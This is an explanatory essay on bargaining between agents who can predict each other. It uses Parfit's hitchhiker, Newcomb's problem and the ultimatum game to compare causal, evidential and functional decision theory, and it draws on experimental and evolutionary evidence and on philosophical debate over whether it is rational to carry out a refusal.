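# Holding out for better terms and rewarding motives when bargainers can predict each other

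## Bargaining with someone who can tell what you will do

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. It describes a bargain in which one side delivers first and can tell whether the other will pay later. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined that his car had broken down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, but he cannot pay until they arrive. He is also "transparent", meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. And he knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he would break the promise. Because he knows this and cannot hide it, the stranger refuses, and he spends the night in the desert.

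The version that most people now discuss has higher stakes. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009), the traveller is about to die of thirst, and the driver is perfectly selfish and extremely good at reading faces. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in town, death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy.

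The driver gains from the trip only if the traveller pays him, and he can't force her to pay after they arrive. So he asks whether she will. She thinks ahead to their arrival in town. Paying then would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing, because she would already be out of the desert. If she is the sort of person who chooses acts by their future benefit to her, she will keep the money. She can work this out while still in the desert, so her "yes" would be a lie, and the driver sees this in her face and leaves without her.

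Suppose the driver is 99% accurate with honest and dishonest travellers alike. A traveller who would pay gets the ride 99 times in 100 and pays $1,000; once in 100 times the driver misjudges her and she dies. Her average loss is $10,990. A traveller who would not pay gets a free ride once in 100 times and otherwise dies, for an average loss of $990,000. At these stakes, the traveller who would pay has the smaller average loss as long as the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky also argues that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces is enough, provided the traveller values the increase in her chance of survival at more than $1,000.

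Deciding in the desert to keep her promise would save her, but Parfit argued that nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. She therefore cannot make this decision if she is sure that in town she will act only on what is then best for her. She can make it only if she is already the sort of person who sometimes does what is worse for herself.

Parfit distinguished this from ordinary bad judgement. A man who steals whenever he expects to get away with it may often misjudge his chances, and then his own acts harm him. The traveller never chooses an act that is worse for her than another, but she still loses because of what she would do in a town she never reaches. On the self-interest theory Parfit was examining, she ought to make herself trustworthy if she can, even though paying would still be irrational. Whether it is irrational to pay once she is safe is still disputed.

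A *policy*, or disposition, is what an agent would do in each situation it might face, including situations that never arise. "Pay on reaching town" can be the traveller's policy even if she dies in the desert. A *predictor* is an agent whose forecast of another's choice depends on how the other decides. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a good predictor and the person it forecasts to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same answer to the same sum even if their designs differ. Correlation alone is not enough. Two calculators may both happen to be pink, but if the owner of one had bought a green model instead, the other would still be pink. Similarly, a driver who turns away every traveller because the last three cheated him is not a predictor of this traveller, because how she decides makes no difference to him.

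### Dividing a surplus

The hitchhiker case has a fixed price, and the only question is whether the deal happens. In most bargains, the two sides must also settle how much each gets. Economists study that question in its simplest form with the ultimatum game. An experimenter puts up a sum, say $10, for two people who will play only once and cannot haggle. The proposer offers a split. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer named. If the responder refuses, both get nothing.

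*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Guth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reports the original experiment. If both players care only about money, standard game theory predicts that the responder will accept any positive amount and that the proposer, expecting this, will offer next to nothing. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, players divided sums of 4 or 10 German marks. The average offer was 37% of the money, and the most common offer, made in 7 of 21 games, was an equal split. When the players returned a week later, the average fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. The stakes were small and the games few, but the average offers were well above what the theory predicts.

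The game resembles any trade in which neither side has anyone else to deal with. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one person who wants it. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale produces a total gain, or *surplus*, of $3,000. The price determines how they divide it. At $5,001, the seller gains $1 and the buyer gains $2,999; at $7,999, the gains are reversed. If they can't agree on a price, neither gains anything.

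Now suppose the buyer seems certain to refuse any price above $5,300. The seller can accept a gain of $300, a tenth of the surplus, or keep the car. A responder offered $1 out of $10 in the laboratory game faces the same choice. A real sale differs because the parties can make counter-offers and may have reputations to think about. Yudkowsky notes that wage talks between a union and a company may be a closer match, because the union can shut the company down and there are no rival bids to show either side what a normal price would be.

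### Three rules for choosing

Three theories of rational choice address what the traveller should do in town and what the responder should do when offered $1. Under each theory, the agent should weight the value of every possible outcome of an act by a probability, add up the results and choose the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability to use.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act using the probability that it would bring about an outcome. The agent holds fixed whatever the act cannot affect, including any forecast someone has already made, and picks the act with the best effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes this as preferring efficacy to auspiciousness, meaning that a good decision aims to produce a good outcome rather than merely a sign of one.

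Evidential decision theory weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, whether or not the act causes that outcome. The agent picks the act that would be the best news, given everything she already knows.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, tells the agent to choose as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. She imagines the procedure giving a different answer, and everything that depends on that answer changing too, including other people's forecasts. The theory is the best-known form of logical decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for working out what depends on a procedure's output. To a referee of their paper, the theory seems both wrong and hard to sell to academic philosophers, for reasons given in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

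Causal and evidential decision theory recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if a 99% accurate predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The causal theorist takes both, because the closed box is already full or empty and the extra $1,000 is there either way. The evidential theorist takes only the closed box, because agents who do so get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000. The functional theorist also takes only the closed box, but because the prediction depends on the output of her own decision procedure.

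In the hitchhiker case, though, causal and evidential agents would both refuse to pay. Once in town, the causal agent sees that paying cannot affect a rescue that is over. The evidential agent can already see that she is in town, so paying would tell her nothing new about whether she got there, only that she is $1,000 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the driver, foreseeing this, leaves both to die. The functional agent pays. When she imagines her procedure giving the answer "refuse", she has to imagine that the driver foresaw it and that she never reached town.

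Causal and evidential responders both accept an offer of $1 out of $10. The causal responder accepts because $1 is more than nothing and her answer cannot change an offer already made. The evidential responder accepts because she already knows the offer, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. The functional responder's decision depends on whether the proposer chose the offer by predicting her answer. If he did not, she accepts too. If he did, her readiness to accept may be why he offered so little, and she may do better with a policy of refusing. To follow that policy after hearing the offer, she must be *updateless*, which means following the policy that looked best before she made her current observation. Under the other two theories, she starts from the offer she has received.

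### Who can predict whom

Suppose first that neither player can predict the other. The proposer has to guess how people in general respond, and this responder's policy cannot affect his guess. A disposition to refuse $1 would therefore only lose her the dollar. Under all three theories, she should accept if she cares only about money and will not play again.

When only the proposer can predict, he can foresee the responder's reply to every whole-dollar offer from $1 to $9 and make the one that leaves him the most. If he foresees that she will accept anything, he offers $1. If he foresees that she will refuse anything below $9, his best option is to offer $9 and keep $1, and Yudkowsky expects a causal or evidential proposer to do that. The responder needs to know only that he is predicting her and that he wants money. The hitchhiker is in the same position with her driver, who only reacts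 to what he sees in her face.

When only the responder can predict, her foresight does her little good. She may know in advance that he will offer $1, but he cannot predict her reply, so a policy of refusing low offers will not lead him to offer more. The proposer may even gain the advantage. If a seller can tell that the buyer really will walk away above $5,300, but the buyer cannot tell how firm the seller is, the seller has a strong reason to sell for $5,300.

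If both bargainers can predict each other, each wants the other to be the one who adapts. The responder wants the proposer to foresee that she will hold out for $9. The proposer foresees this but has good reason to be someone who doesn't reward such demands, and the responder can foresee that too. Yudkowsky described this regress in 2009. He wrote that his theory worked only when the other side's choice was a simple function of one's own, either by stipulation or because the two positions were symmetrical. The proposer and responder are not in symmetrical positions. In a later discussion of the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky reported that nobody had derived a formal solution from scratch for two agents who can predict each other.

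Perfect foresight is an idealisation, and in everyday bargaining a rough prediction can change an offer. Suppose the owner of the used car has lived in the town for thirty years and once hauled a boat home from market rather than sell it cheaply, and the buyer has heard the story. He could offer $5,300, which would leave him $2,700 of the surplus, or $6,500, which he is sure she would accept and which would leave him $1,500. The higher offer is better for him on average if he thinks the chance that she would refuse $5,300 is above four in nine, or about 44%. A piece of gossip, and perhaps her expression when he mentioned the price, may be enough to convince him that it is, in which case her character earns her another $1,200.

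If the owner expects to sell other things in the same town, refusing a low offer today builds a reputation that causes better offers later, so a causal decision theorist can recommend refusing. The theories disagree when the owner expects no later sales and refusing can help only because the buyer predicted it.

### Two questions about foreseen dispositions

*Holding out* means refusing a deal that is better than no deal, under a policy meant to bring better offers. The car owner would be $300 better off selling at $5,300 than keeping the car. Can it be rational for her to refuse that price, given that being known to refuse it brings the offer of $6,500?

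The other question is whether to pay, favour or penalise people for their *motives*, the reasons they act, as well as for what they do. Two drivers might each take a traveller to town and receive $1,000, though one would have driven past without the promise of money and the other would have helped for free. They did the same thing, but what each would have done under different rewards shows that their motives differ. A well-intentioned traveller might wonder whether to pay them alike.

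In both cases, a disposition creates an incentive once others can predict it. Buyers who know that the owner turns down low offers have a reason to make higher ones. Drivers who know how travellers respond to different motives have a reason to develop the motive that travellers favour, or at least to appear to have it. These effects come before any refusal or reward, and the owner may never have to refuse an offer if buyers expect low ones to be turned down.

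## When a policy of refusing low offers pays

A proposer who knows that a responder turns down low offers has to take that into account when deciding what to offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, illustrate this with a game in which two people divide €4 in whole euros. The proposer predicts how the responder would reply to each possible split and proposes the one that leaves him the most. If she would accept any offer, even nothing, he keeps all €4. If she would refuse €0 and €1, either of those offers would leave him with nothing, so he offers €2, the least she would accept, and keeps the other €2.

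He is equally greedy in both cases. He offers the least she will accept under her policy, so the policy determines how much he offers. It costs her nothing as long as he predicts it correctly, because she loses money only when she refuses an offer, and he has no reason to make one she would refuse.

### Nine dollars out of ten

This mechanism can win the responder more than an equal split. In Yudkowsky's extreme case, a causal or evidential proposer and an updateless functional responder divide $10, and each can predict the other perfectly. Suppose the responder chooses her policy by searching for proofs. She first looks for a proof that some policy would bring her $10, but there is none, because a proposer left with nothing gains nothing from the deal. She then looks for a proof that some policy would bring her $9 and finds one, because a proposer who foresees her refusing anything less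 will settle for the remaining dollar. She therefore adopts the policy of refusing anything below $9, and the proposer offers her $9.

The proposer does badly for the same reason that a causal responder settles for $1. Each treats the other's policy as fixed and chooses the best response to it. If a functional proposer meets a causal or evidential responder, Yudkowsky expects him to offer $1 and her to take it. In both pairings, the larger share goes to the player whose policy the other takes as given. The argument for refusing low offers therefore depends on the proposer adapting to the responder's policy, and it fails if he has his own policy against rewarding such demands.

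A causal responder can get the same result if she can bind herself in advance. In *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an online post about splitting $100, the responder promises a friend $10,000 if she ever accepts less than $99.99. *The Ultimatum Game*, another post, has her show the proposer a contract under which $1,000 is destroyed if she accepts anything but a 99–1 split in her favour. If the $1,000 is her own, accepting $20 would leave her $980 worse off, so she should refuse it even under causal decision theory. The proposer must see the contract before he makes his offer, and he must not have signed one himself. Most responders have no such contract, so what they gain from being disposed to refuse low offers depends on how well the proposer can detect that disposition.

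### How accurate the prediction has to be

Yudkowsky's proposer makes no mistakes about the responder. The following example, which uses invented numbers, allows for mistakes. Some responders accept any offer, and others refuse every offer below an amount *H*. Before the proposer divides the $10, he gets a report on which type he faces, and the report is correct with probability *a* for either type. He offers *H* if the report is "refuses" and a lower amount, *L*, if it is "accepts".

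A responder who holds out gets *H* when the report is correct. When it is wrong, he offers *L*, she refuses and both get nothing, so she earns *aH* on average. A responder who accepts anything gets *L* when the report is correct and *H* when it is wrong, for an average of *aL* + (1 − *a*)*H*. Holding out earns more when

*aH* > *aL* + (1 − *a*)*H*, which is the same as *a* > *H*/(2*H* − *L*).

With *H* at $5 and *L* at $2, holding out earns more on average than accepting anything only if the report is correct more than 62.5% of the time. At 70%, holding out earns $3.50 on average and accepting anything earns $2.90. At 55%, holding out earns $2.75 and accepting anything earns $3.35, because the proposer too often mistakes the hold-out for someone who will accept $2.

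By the formula, the more the responder demands, the less accurate the report needs to be. If she demands $9 and the low offer is $1, any accuracy above 52.9% is enough. So if the proposer acts on the report whatever it costs him, she should ask for nearly everything, even if he predicts people barely better than chance. The formula assumes that he does act on it, but he may have no reason to.

Suppose that half of all responders hold out for $9, and the proposer faces one whose report reads "refuses". If he offers $9, he keeps $1 for certain. If he offers $1, he keeps $9 only when the report is wrong, which is worth $9 × (1 − *a*) on average, where *a* is the probability that the report is correct. Offering $9 is therefore at least as good for him only when *a* is at least 8/9, or about 89%. Below that, he offers $1 to everybody, so a responder who accepts anything gets $1 and one who holds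 out gets nothing. At 80% accuracy, a responder following the formula would hold out and earn nothing by it.

A demand for $5 is much easier for the proposer to satisfy when the low offer is $2. He keeps $5 by meeting it, so he offers $5 even on a weakly reliable report that the responder will refuse $2. He is more cautious about a report that the responder will accept, because a $2 offer leaves him with nothing if the report is wrong. With half of all responders holding out, he makes the low offer only when the report's accuracy, *a*, is above 62.5%, and below that he offers everyone $5. The modest demand therefore does no worse than accepting at any accuracy, and does better when *a* is above 62.5%.

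How far the proposer should believe a warning depends on the share of responders who hold out. If only one responder in ten does, most reports of "refuses" will be wrong even when reports are correct 80% of the time.

| Demand and low offer | Accuracy above which holding out earns more, if the proposer always follows the report | Accuracy above which following it pays him, if half hold out | Accuracy above which following it pays him, if one in ten holds out |
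|---|---|---|---|
| $5 against $2 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 84.4% |
| $7 against $2 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 93.8% |
| $9 against $1 | 52.9% | 88.9% | 98.6% |

The first people to refuse low offers in a population that accepts everything are therefore the least likely to benefit. Large demands work only if proposers have more foresight than most real ones do.

### What strangers can tell from a face

Experimenters have measured how well people predict refusals. In *Predictably Angry* (2014), van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues photographed 131 responders in Tilburg before telling them what game they would play. Each proposer then offered a responder either €2 or €5 out of €9. Every responder offered €5 accepted, and 20 of the 69 offered €2 refused. In Amsterdam, 304 other people looked at photographs or short silent videos of pairs of responders, one who had refused €2 and one who had accepted it, and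 guessed which one had refused.

People who saw photographs guessed correctly almost 55% of the time. Those who saw videos were right 51.7% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% for the quarter of refusers who became angriest at the low offer.

The offers of 2 and 5 are the same as in the illustration, where holding out required 62.5% accuracy to pay off. Observers were less accurate than that, even though they picked the refuser out of a pair, which is probably easier than judging one stranger alone. A proposer who cared only about money should also have ignored what he saw, because the offer of €2 left proposers with €4.97 on average, against €4 for the offer of €5. Even if a report with 55% accuracy had predicted a refusal, the low offer would have been worth about €4.67 to him. He would have needed a report with about 65% accuracy to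 change his mind.

Faces may reveal more than people notice. In 69% of the pairs, the refuser had the less symmetrical face, so observers would have guessed much more accurately by always picking that one. But there were only 20 refusers, so the figure could be due to chance. Of the 131 proposers, 62 offered €5 without seeing the responder, perhaps because they cared about fairness or expected more refusals than they would have met.

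Outside the laboratory, bargainers often know how someone has behaved before. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher in which proposers could see which offers a responder had accepted or refused from other people. Responders held out for more when they knew proposers could see this record. Some were presumably trying to seem tougher than they were. But responders still refused some offers when proposers could not see the record.

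### When refusal survives evolution

Evolutionary game theorists study the same problem without assuming that anyone calculates. In their models, each member of a population has a fixed offer as proposer and a threshold, the lowest offer it accepts as responder. Members that earn more leave more copies of themselves, through children or imitators, and random changes called mutations introduce new strategies. If proposers learn nothing about responders, refusing an offer only loses money, so thresholds fall and then offers fall too.

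*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) begins with a version of the game that allows only a high offer and a low one. Selfish players offer the low amount and accept it. Fair players offer the high amount and refuse the low one. Easy-going players offer the high amount but would accept the low one. If everyone offers the high amount, fair and easy-going players earn the same, because nobody makes the low offer that they would respond to differently. Their numbers then drift at random until easy-going players are common enough for selfish proposers to exploit. The selfish strategy eventually takes over, whatever mix of strategies the population started with.

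Nowak and his colleagues then supposed that generous proposers sometimes learn that a responder accepts low offers, and reduce their average offer to her by a small amount. Easy-going players now earn less than fair ones, so they no longer become common enough to let selfish players take over. Either the selfish or the fair strategy can win, depending on which is common at the start, but the fair one has the advantage. If the high offer is 40% of the money and proposers cut it by 10 percentage points, selfish players win against fair players only if they begin with more than 70% of the population. Because mutations keep changing the mix of strategies, the fair strategy is more likely to win in the long run.

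They also simulated 100 players with a full range of offers and thresholds, each playing about 50 games per generation in each role. A fraction of the population learned of each accepted offer. If a proposer knew that a responder had accepted less than he usually offered, he offered her only that lower amount. When nobody learned of accepted offers, offers and thresholds settled near zero. As the fraction who learned of them grew, both rose towards half the money.

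They stopped at half partly because Nowak and colleagues did not let any player demand more as a responder than it kept as a proposer. They explain in a note that without this rule, if proposers know each responder's threshold perfectly, they evolve to offer almost everything. Yudkowsky's $9 result thus has a counterpart among players who do no reasoning. The simulation supports the claim that being readable protects a responder from low offers much more strongly than the claim that it produces equal splits.

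Other modellers tried to explain refusal without letting proposers observe anything. They argued that proposers lose more from their mistakes than responders do. A responder who refuses €1 out of €10 loses €1, but a proposer who offers €1 when €2 would have been accepted loses €8. Selection therefore removes overly stingy proposers faster than overly demanding responders, and the demanding responders who remain make it worthwhile to offer more. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson built a model of this kind in 1995 for a very large population, and Rand and colleagues built one in 2013 for a population of 100. In both models, offers and thresholds were well above zero.

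Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt both models and traced most of the effect to an assumption about mutation. In the originals, a mutant's strategy was equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range. In a population where everyone demands almost nothing, nearly every such mutant demands more, so mutation raises thresholds regardless of selection. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited mutants to small steps from their parents' strategies, offers and thresholds dropped considerably. They could still raise the averages by making earnings matter less to reproduction. But when earnings barely matter, strategies change at random and average out near the middle of the range, so the higher averages don't explain why people refuse low offers.

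They also found a mismatch that more favourable settings cannot fix. Across eight experiments, more responders had thresholds between a quarter and a half of the money than below a quarter. If refusing only ever costs money, lower thresholds should always be more common than higher ones, and zero should be the most common. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that any successful model must include some benefit from refusing. This is good evidence against the idea that refusals are just errors that selection has not yet removed, but it doesn't show what the benefit is.

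Their own candidate explanation is commitment. They gave proposers a fixed chance of seeing a responder's threshold and let three traits evolve: what a proposer offers when he cannot see the threshold, the most he will offer to match it when he can, and the threshold itself. They dropped the rule that Nowak and his colleagues had imposed. When proposers never see the threshold, refusal brings no benefit and thresholds stay low. As the chance of seeing it rises, average thresholds rise too, because a demanding responder gains from every proposer who sees her threshold and is willing to match it. Proposers who cannot see it also raise their offers, because low offers now often fail. When proposers always see the threshold, their best reply is to match any that leaves them something, so the advantage shifts entirely to responders.

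Observation does not have to be frequent or precise for this to work. If demanding responders get slightly better offers on average, the whole population can move to a state where even a proposer with no information does best to make a sizeable offer. This makes the photograph results less discouraging. In the earlier illustration, a responder who refused $2 and held out for $5 would not gain on average if proposers were 55% accurate. But the minimum offer that responders accept can evolve in much smaller steps, and a responder who raises it only slightly risks less.

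The simulation's weak point is that it fixes the chance of observation in advance. A responder would do best if proposers believed she refused low offers but she actually accepted them. As such pretenders spread, the signs of toughness become less reliable and proposers have less reason to heed them. Akdeniz and van Veelen concede this but note that a population with no commitment is also unstable, since a pretender could profit there too. They expect a permanent struggle between proposers, responders who really refuse low offers and responders who only appear to. How much genuine refusal survives depends on how hard it is to fake, which their simulation does not model.

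Refusing a low offer can also pay when proposers can't observe responders, if another offer may follow. *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014) describes simulations in which players decide partly at random and may continue after a refusal. Randomness leads proposers to offer more to avoid refusals, and the chance of another round lets responders wait for a good offer. Fairness evolved even though proposers knew nothing about individual responders. This benefit is different from the one that prediction brings. A responder who refuses €1 because €4 may come next is choosing the act with the better effects, as causal decision theory recommends.

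### Where refusing gains nothing

A proposer who cannot predict an individual responder can still know how people generally behave. According to *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game*, responders in rich Western societies refuse offers below 20% about half the time and almost always accept 40% to 50%. For a $10 game, Yudkowsky quotes acceptance rates of 96% for an offer of $5, 79% for $4, 45% for $3, 27% for $2 and 20% for $1. Against those responders, offering $5 earns the proposer $4.80 on average, while offering $1 earns him $1.80. He therefore does better by being generous to a stranger, who benefits from other people's refusals and would receive the same offer even if her own policy were to accept $1.

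When the offer does not depend on any forecast of the responder's behavior, she gains nothing by refusing. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* imagines a "5%-Bot", a machine that offers 5% whatever the responder is like, and says that even an updateless responder should accept. No policy of hers could have brought a better offer. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since the field will not yield more if the farmer leaves the crop to rot. He also considers an experimenter who forbids the proposer to offer more than $2. A functional responder who would refuse $2 from a free proposer should accept it from this one, because he could not have offered more however well he predicted her.

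A responder with a reputation for refusing can lose the chance to play. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that proposers who can choose their partners prefer people who refuse less. The owner of the only used car in town can hold out because the buyer has nowhere else to go. If three neighbours were selling similar cars, a buyer who foresaw her refusal would go to one of them instead.

The hardest case is a human stranger met once. Another commenter on the same post describes people who play alone in their rooms, through accounts that change names after every game, and asks whether anyone should still refuse one cent. A reply points out that if people accepted one cent, everyone would get one-cent offers. That is true of the population, but it does not show that one responder gains by refusing, because the proposer knows only the average, which a single refusal barely changes. A functional decision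 theorist could answer that the responder is also settling the choice of everyone who reasons as she does, and that together they may be numerous enough to affect what proposers expect. Nobody knows how many such people there are. If other responders will refuse or accept regardless of what she does, she earns most by taking the cent.

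## Whether it is rational to carry out the refusal

Suppose a responder has a policy of refusing anything below $5 out of $10, and the proposer has just offered her $2. She cares only about money, and nobody she deals with later will know what she did. If she accepts, she gets $2. If she refuses, she gets nothing, and refusing cannot change an offer he has already made. Her policy gave her a good chance of $5, but this time it didn't work. Is it still rational for her to refuse?

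The disposition to refuse is worth having if responders who have it make more money on average than those who don't. Few people deny that this can happen when proposers predict well, but people disagree about whether it makes the refusal itself rational. Refusing is rational only if a responder who has been offered $2 has better reason to turn it down than to take it.

Philosophers had a similar dispute in the 1980s about nuclear deterrence. A government might prevent an attack by sincerely intending to retaliate, even though retaliation after an attack would only add to the deaths. Dworkin (1985) describes two camps in *Nuclear Intentions*. Gregory Kavka and David Lewis treated making the threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions. Dworkin and David Gauthier held that if the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification.

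### Gauthier's argument

Gauthier often used an example adapted from the philosopher David Hume, which he retells in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, returning the help would only leave him worse off. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so each harvests alone.

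In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two kinds of people who face such choices. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever has the best expected results for her. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects to do better by cooperating than she would if nobody cooperated, even when she would do better still by cheating. Suppose that mutual cooperation is worth *c* to each person and mutual non-cooperation is worth a smaller amount, *d*, and that everyone can tell which kind of maximiser each person is. Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximiser, so she gets *d*. A constrained maximiser who has a chance *p* of meeting another can expect *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, which is more than *d* whenever *p* is above zero.

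Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, discusses several objections to this calculation. The calculation considers only two dispositions and assumes that both are visible. It also doesn't guarantee that two constrained maximisers will cooperate, because if each cooperates only when she expects the other to, both may wait. Gauthier could define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but that definition is circular. A responder in the ultimatum game avoids this difficulty because she replies to an offer she can see. Mintoff also objects that Gauthier lets each person treat everyone else's disposition as fixed while choosing her own. This objection still applies to the responder, since the proposer may be choosing a disposition too.

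Gauthier's argument then moves from dispositions to acts. Applied to the responder, it has three premises:

1. A disposition is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition.
2. If a disposition to choose is rational, the choices that express it are rational.
3. The responder's disposition to refuse low offers passes this test, and refusing $2 expresses it.

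It follows that refusing the $2 is rational. The third premise depends on how well the proposer predicts. In the earlier example with offers of $5 and $2, holding out earned more on average than accepting anything if the proposer judged the responder correctly 70% of the time. Holding out therefore satisfies the premise if those are the only two dispositions available to her. A responder who could look like a hold-out and then accept any offer would do better, so the premise also requires her to be bad at pretending. Gauthier makes the same assumption about his farmer.

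The second premise is more controversial. Mintoff states that the act is rational unless something relevant has changed since the person adopted the disposition, apart from what had to change for the occasion to arise. This qualification does not exempt the responder, because she knew from the start that a proposer might misjudge her and offer $2, and her policy was to refuse if that happened.

Gauthier defends the premise by arguing that a person's reasons for acting come from her aims. If she acts successfully on what she takes to be her best reasons and can still expect to do worse by her own aims, he thinks she has misidentified her reasons. The farmer, for instance, cannot sincerely assure his neighbour of help if he knows he will have sufficient reason to withhold it. He also cannot choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because giving it sincerely means intending to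 keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and honour it. According to Gauthier, that gives him a reason to help when the time comes.

### Rational irrationality

Parfit agreed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition to do what is worse for oneself, but denied that this makes acting on that disposition rational. He imagined a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens a safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him briefly insane, and tells the robber to kill the children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee. Parfit called this *rational irrationality*, because it was rational for the man to take the drug even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

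Gauthier's defenders could say that a drugged man is not choosing for reasons, so his case is unlike the responder's. Another of Parfit's stories is harder to dismiss. Two people who can read each other perfectly share an island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he makes the other work as his slave. The slave turns himself into someone who always ignores threats, which should free him, since threatening him is now pointless. But the man with the bomb briefly forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If the former slave ignores the threat, both of them die. Parfit concluded that it was rational for him to become a threat-ignorer but would be irrational to ignore this threat.

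The responder is in a similar position, with only $2 at stake. Her disposition to refuse low offers was supposed to prevent them, but she has received one anyway.

According to Parfit (2001), Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat over the coconut would be rational. He later changed his principle, so that acting on a disposition is rational if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes the later view as holding that it is rational to follow a plan only if doing so leaves the person better off than if she had never committed to it. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory supposedly made it rational both to honour assurances and to carry out deterrent threats, while his 1994 theory covered only assurances.

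Under the later test, the farmer should help his neighbour, because even after returning the help he is better off than if he had harvested alone. The hitchhiker should pay the driver, because paying leaves her $1,000 poorer but alive. The responder, however, should take the $2. If she refuses, she leaves with nothing, whereas without her policy she would have accepted whatever he offered and had at least $2. Her policy's chance of getting her $5 does not change this, even if it was worth having, because it has already failed and does not make her better off now.

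Kavka and Lewis thought that Gauthier should never have tied the rationality of an act to the rationality of the disposition behind it. Kavka gave the example of a small country that deters a much larger neighbour by disposing itself to resist any invasion, although resisting would be irrational. One of Gauthier's two replies was that a person who knows that retaliating would be irrational cannot form the intention to retaliate. Mintoff finds this ambiguous. It could mean that nobody can form the intention and remain rational, which is already Kavka's view. It could also mean that nobody can form the intention at all, which is false because people can expose themselves to influences that make them irrational.

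Gauthier also replied that a fully rational person evaluates her policies first and judges the acts they require by that evaluation. Kavka granted that following plans saves time and makes it easier to cooperate. But he thought a rational person also reconsiders a plan when the stakes are significant and new information shows that the plan can no longer serve its purpose. An offer of $2 is such information, though the stakes are small. The car owner who would lose $300 by refusing to sell has more reason to reconsider.

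Mintoff concludes that Gauthier's argument fails for both dispositions and acts, but he thinks the idea behind it is sound and defends a different version. Parfit's examples refute the general claim that it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire. The coconut case also weakens the narrower claim that this holds when other people can foresee the disposition, unless one accepts that the former slave should let the island explode.

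### Resolving in advance

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a way to refuse while staying rational. His "resolute chooser" works out which plan is best, resolves to follow it and later carries it out deliberately. Unlike the man who took the drug, she can still do otherwise. If the responder resolved before the game to refuse anything below $5, and that was the best plan at the time, then under resolute choice she should refuse the $2.

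Greene points out that this works only for people who have a chance to make a resolution. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears of the prediction when the boxes are already in front of her, so McClennen's theory recommends taking both. Similarly, a responder might not learn that she is playing the ultimatum game until the offer arrives. She has made no resolution, so she accepts, and a proposer who predicted this will have offered her little.

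In 2010, Christopher Meacham proposed a theory that doesn't require a person to have actually made a resolution. It recommends acting as one would have bound oneself to act given one's beliefs before any evidence came in. Greene doubts that this settles what to do, because binding oneself to take one box helps only if the prediction has not yet been made, and someone without any evidence has no obvious way to estimate whether it has.

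A hypothetical resolution also needs some connection to the person's real circumstances. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an eccentric who would pay ten million dollars to anyone who became disposed, for a few hours, to tear out some hair on hearing the word "Eureka!" Most people would accept. But somebody who has never met him has no reason to tear out her hair when her roommate shouts the word, even though she would have agreed to do so if he had made her the offer. The responder has a better case for following her hypothetical resolution if a real proposer has tried to predict what she would do and set his offer accordingly.

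Carlsmith leans towards thinking that someone who has been paid for acquiring the hair-tearing disposition still shouldn't act on it. He notes that this intuition depends partly on the eccentric paying her for pressing a button that creates the disposition, whatever she does later. A proposer who can predict the responder, by contrast, reacts to the refusal itself.

### The guaranteed payoff

Functional decision theory has a different defence. It evaluates the act itself differently, so it does not need to show that a good disposition makes a bad act rational. Soares explained this in an exchange with Carlsmith about the hitchhiker. The objection, which Soares attributes to the philosopher Will MacAskill, is that a traveller who pays after reaching town gives up a guaranteed payoff, because she is certain that she is safe and could keep the money.

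Soares replied that the objector is comparing paying with something that cannot happen. The objector imagines the traveller keeping the money once she is in town. But if the driver predicted her accurately, a traveller who would keep the money is still in the desert. So the functional agent compares paying with dying, and chooses to pay.

He compared the case to a problem in which someone can choose a cookie or a bonk on the head, but the description states that she will choose the bonk. The cookie looks better, but taking it would contradict the description. To decide whether to take it, she would need to know what happens if she does. The hitchhiker, however, knows that the driver will leave her behind if she would not pay.

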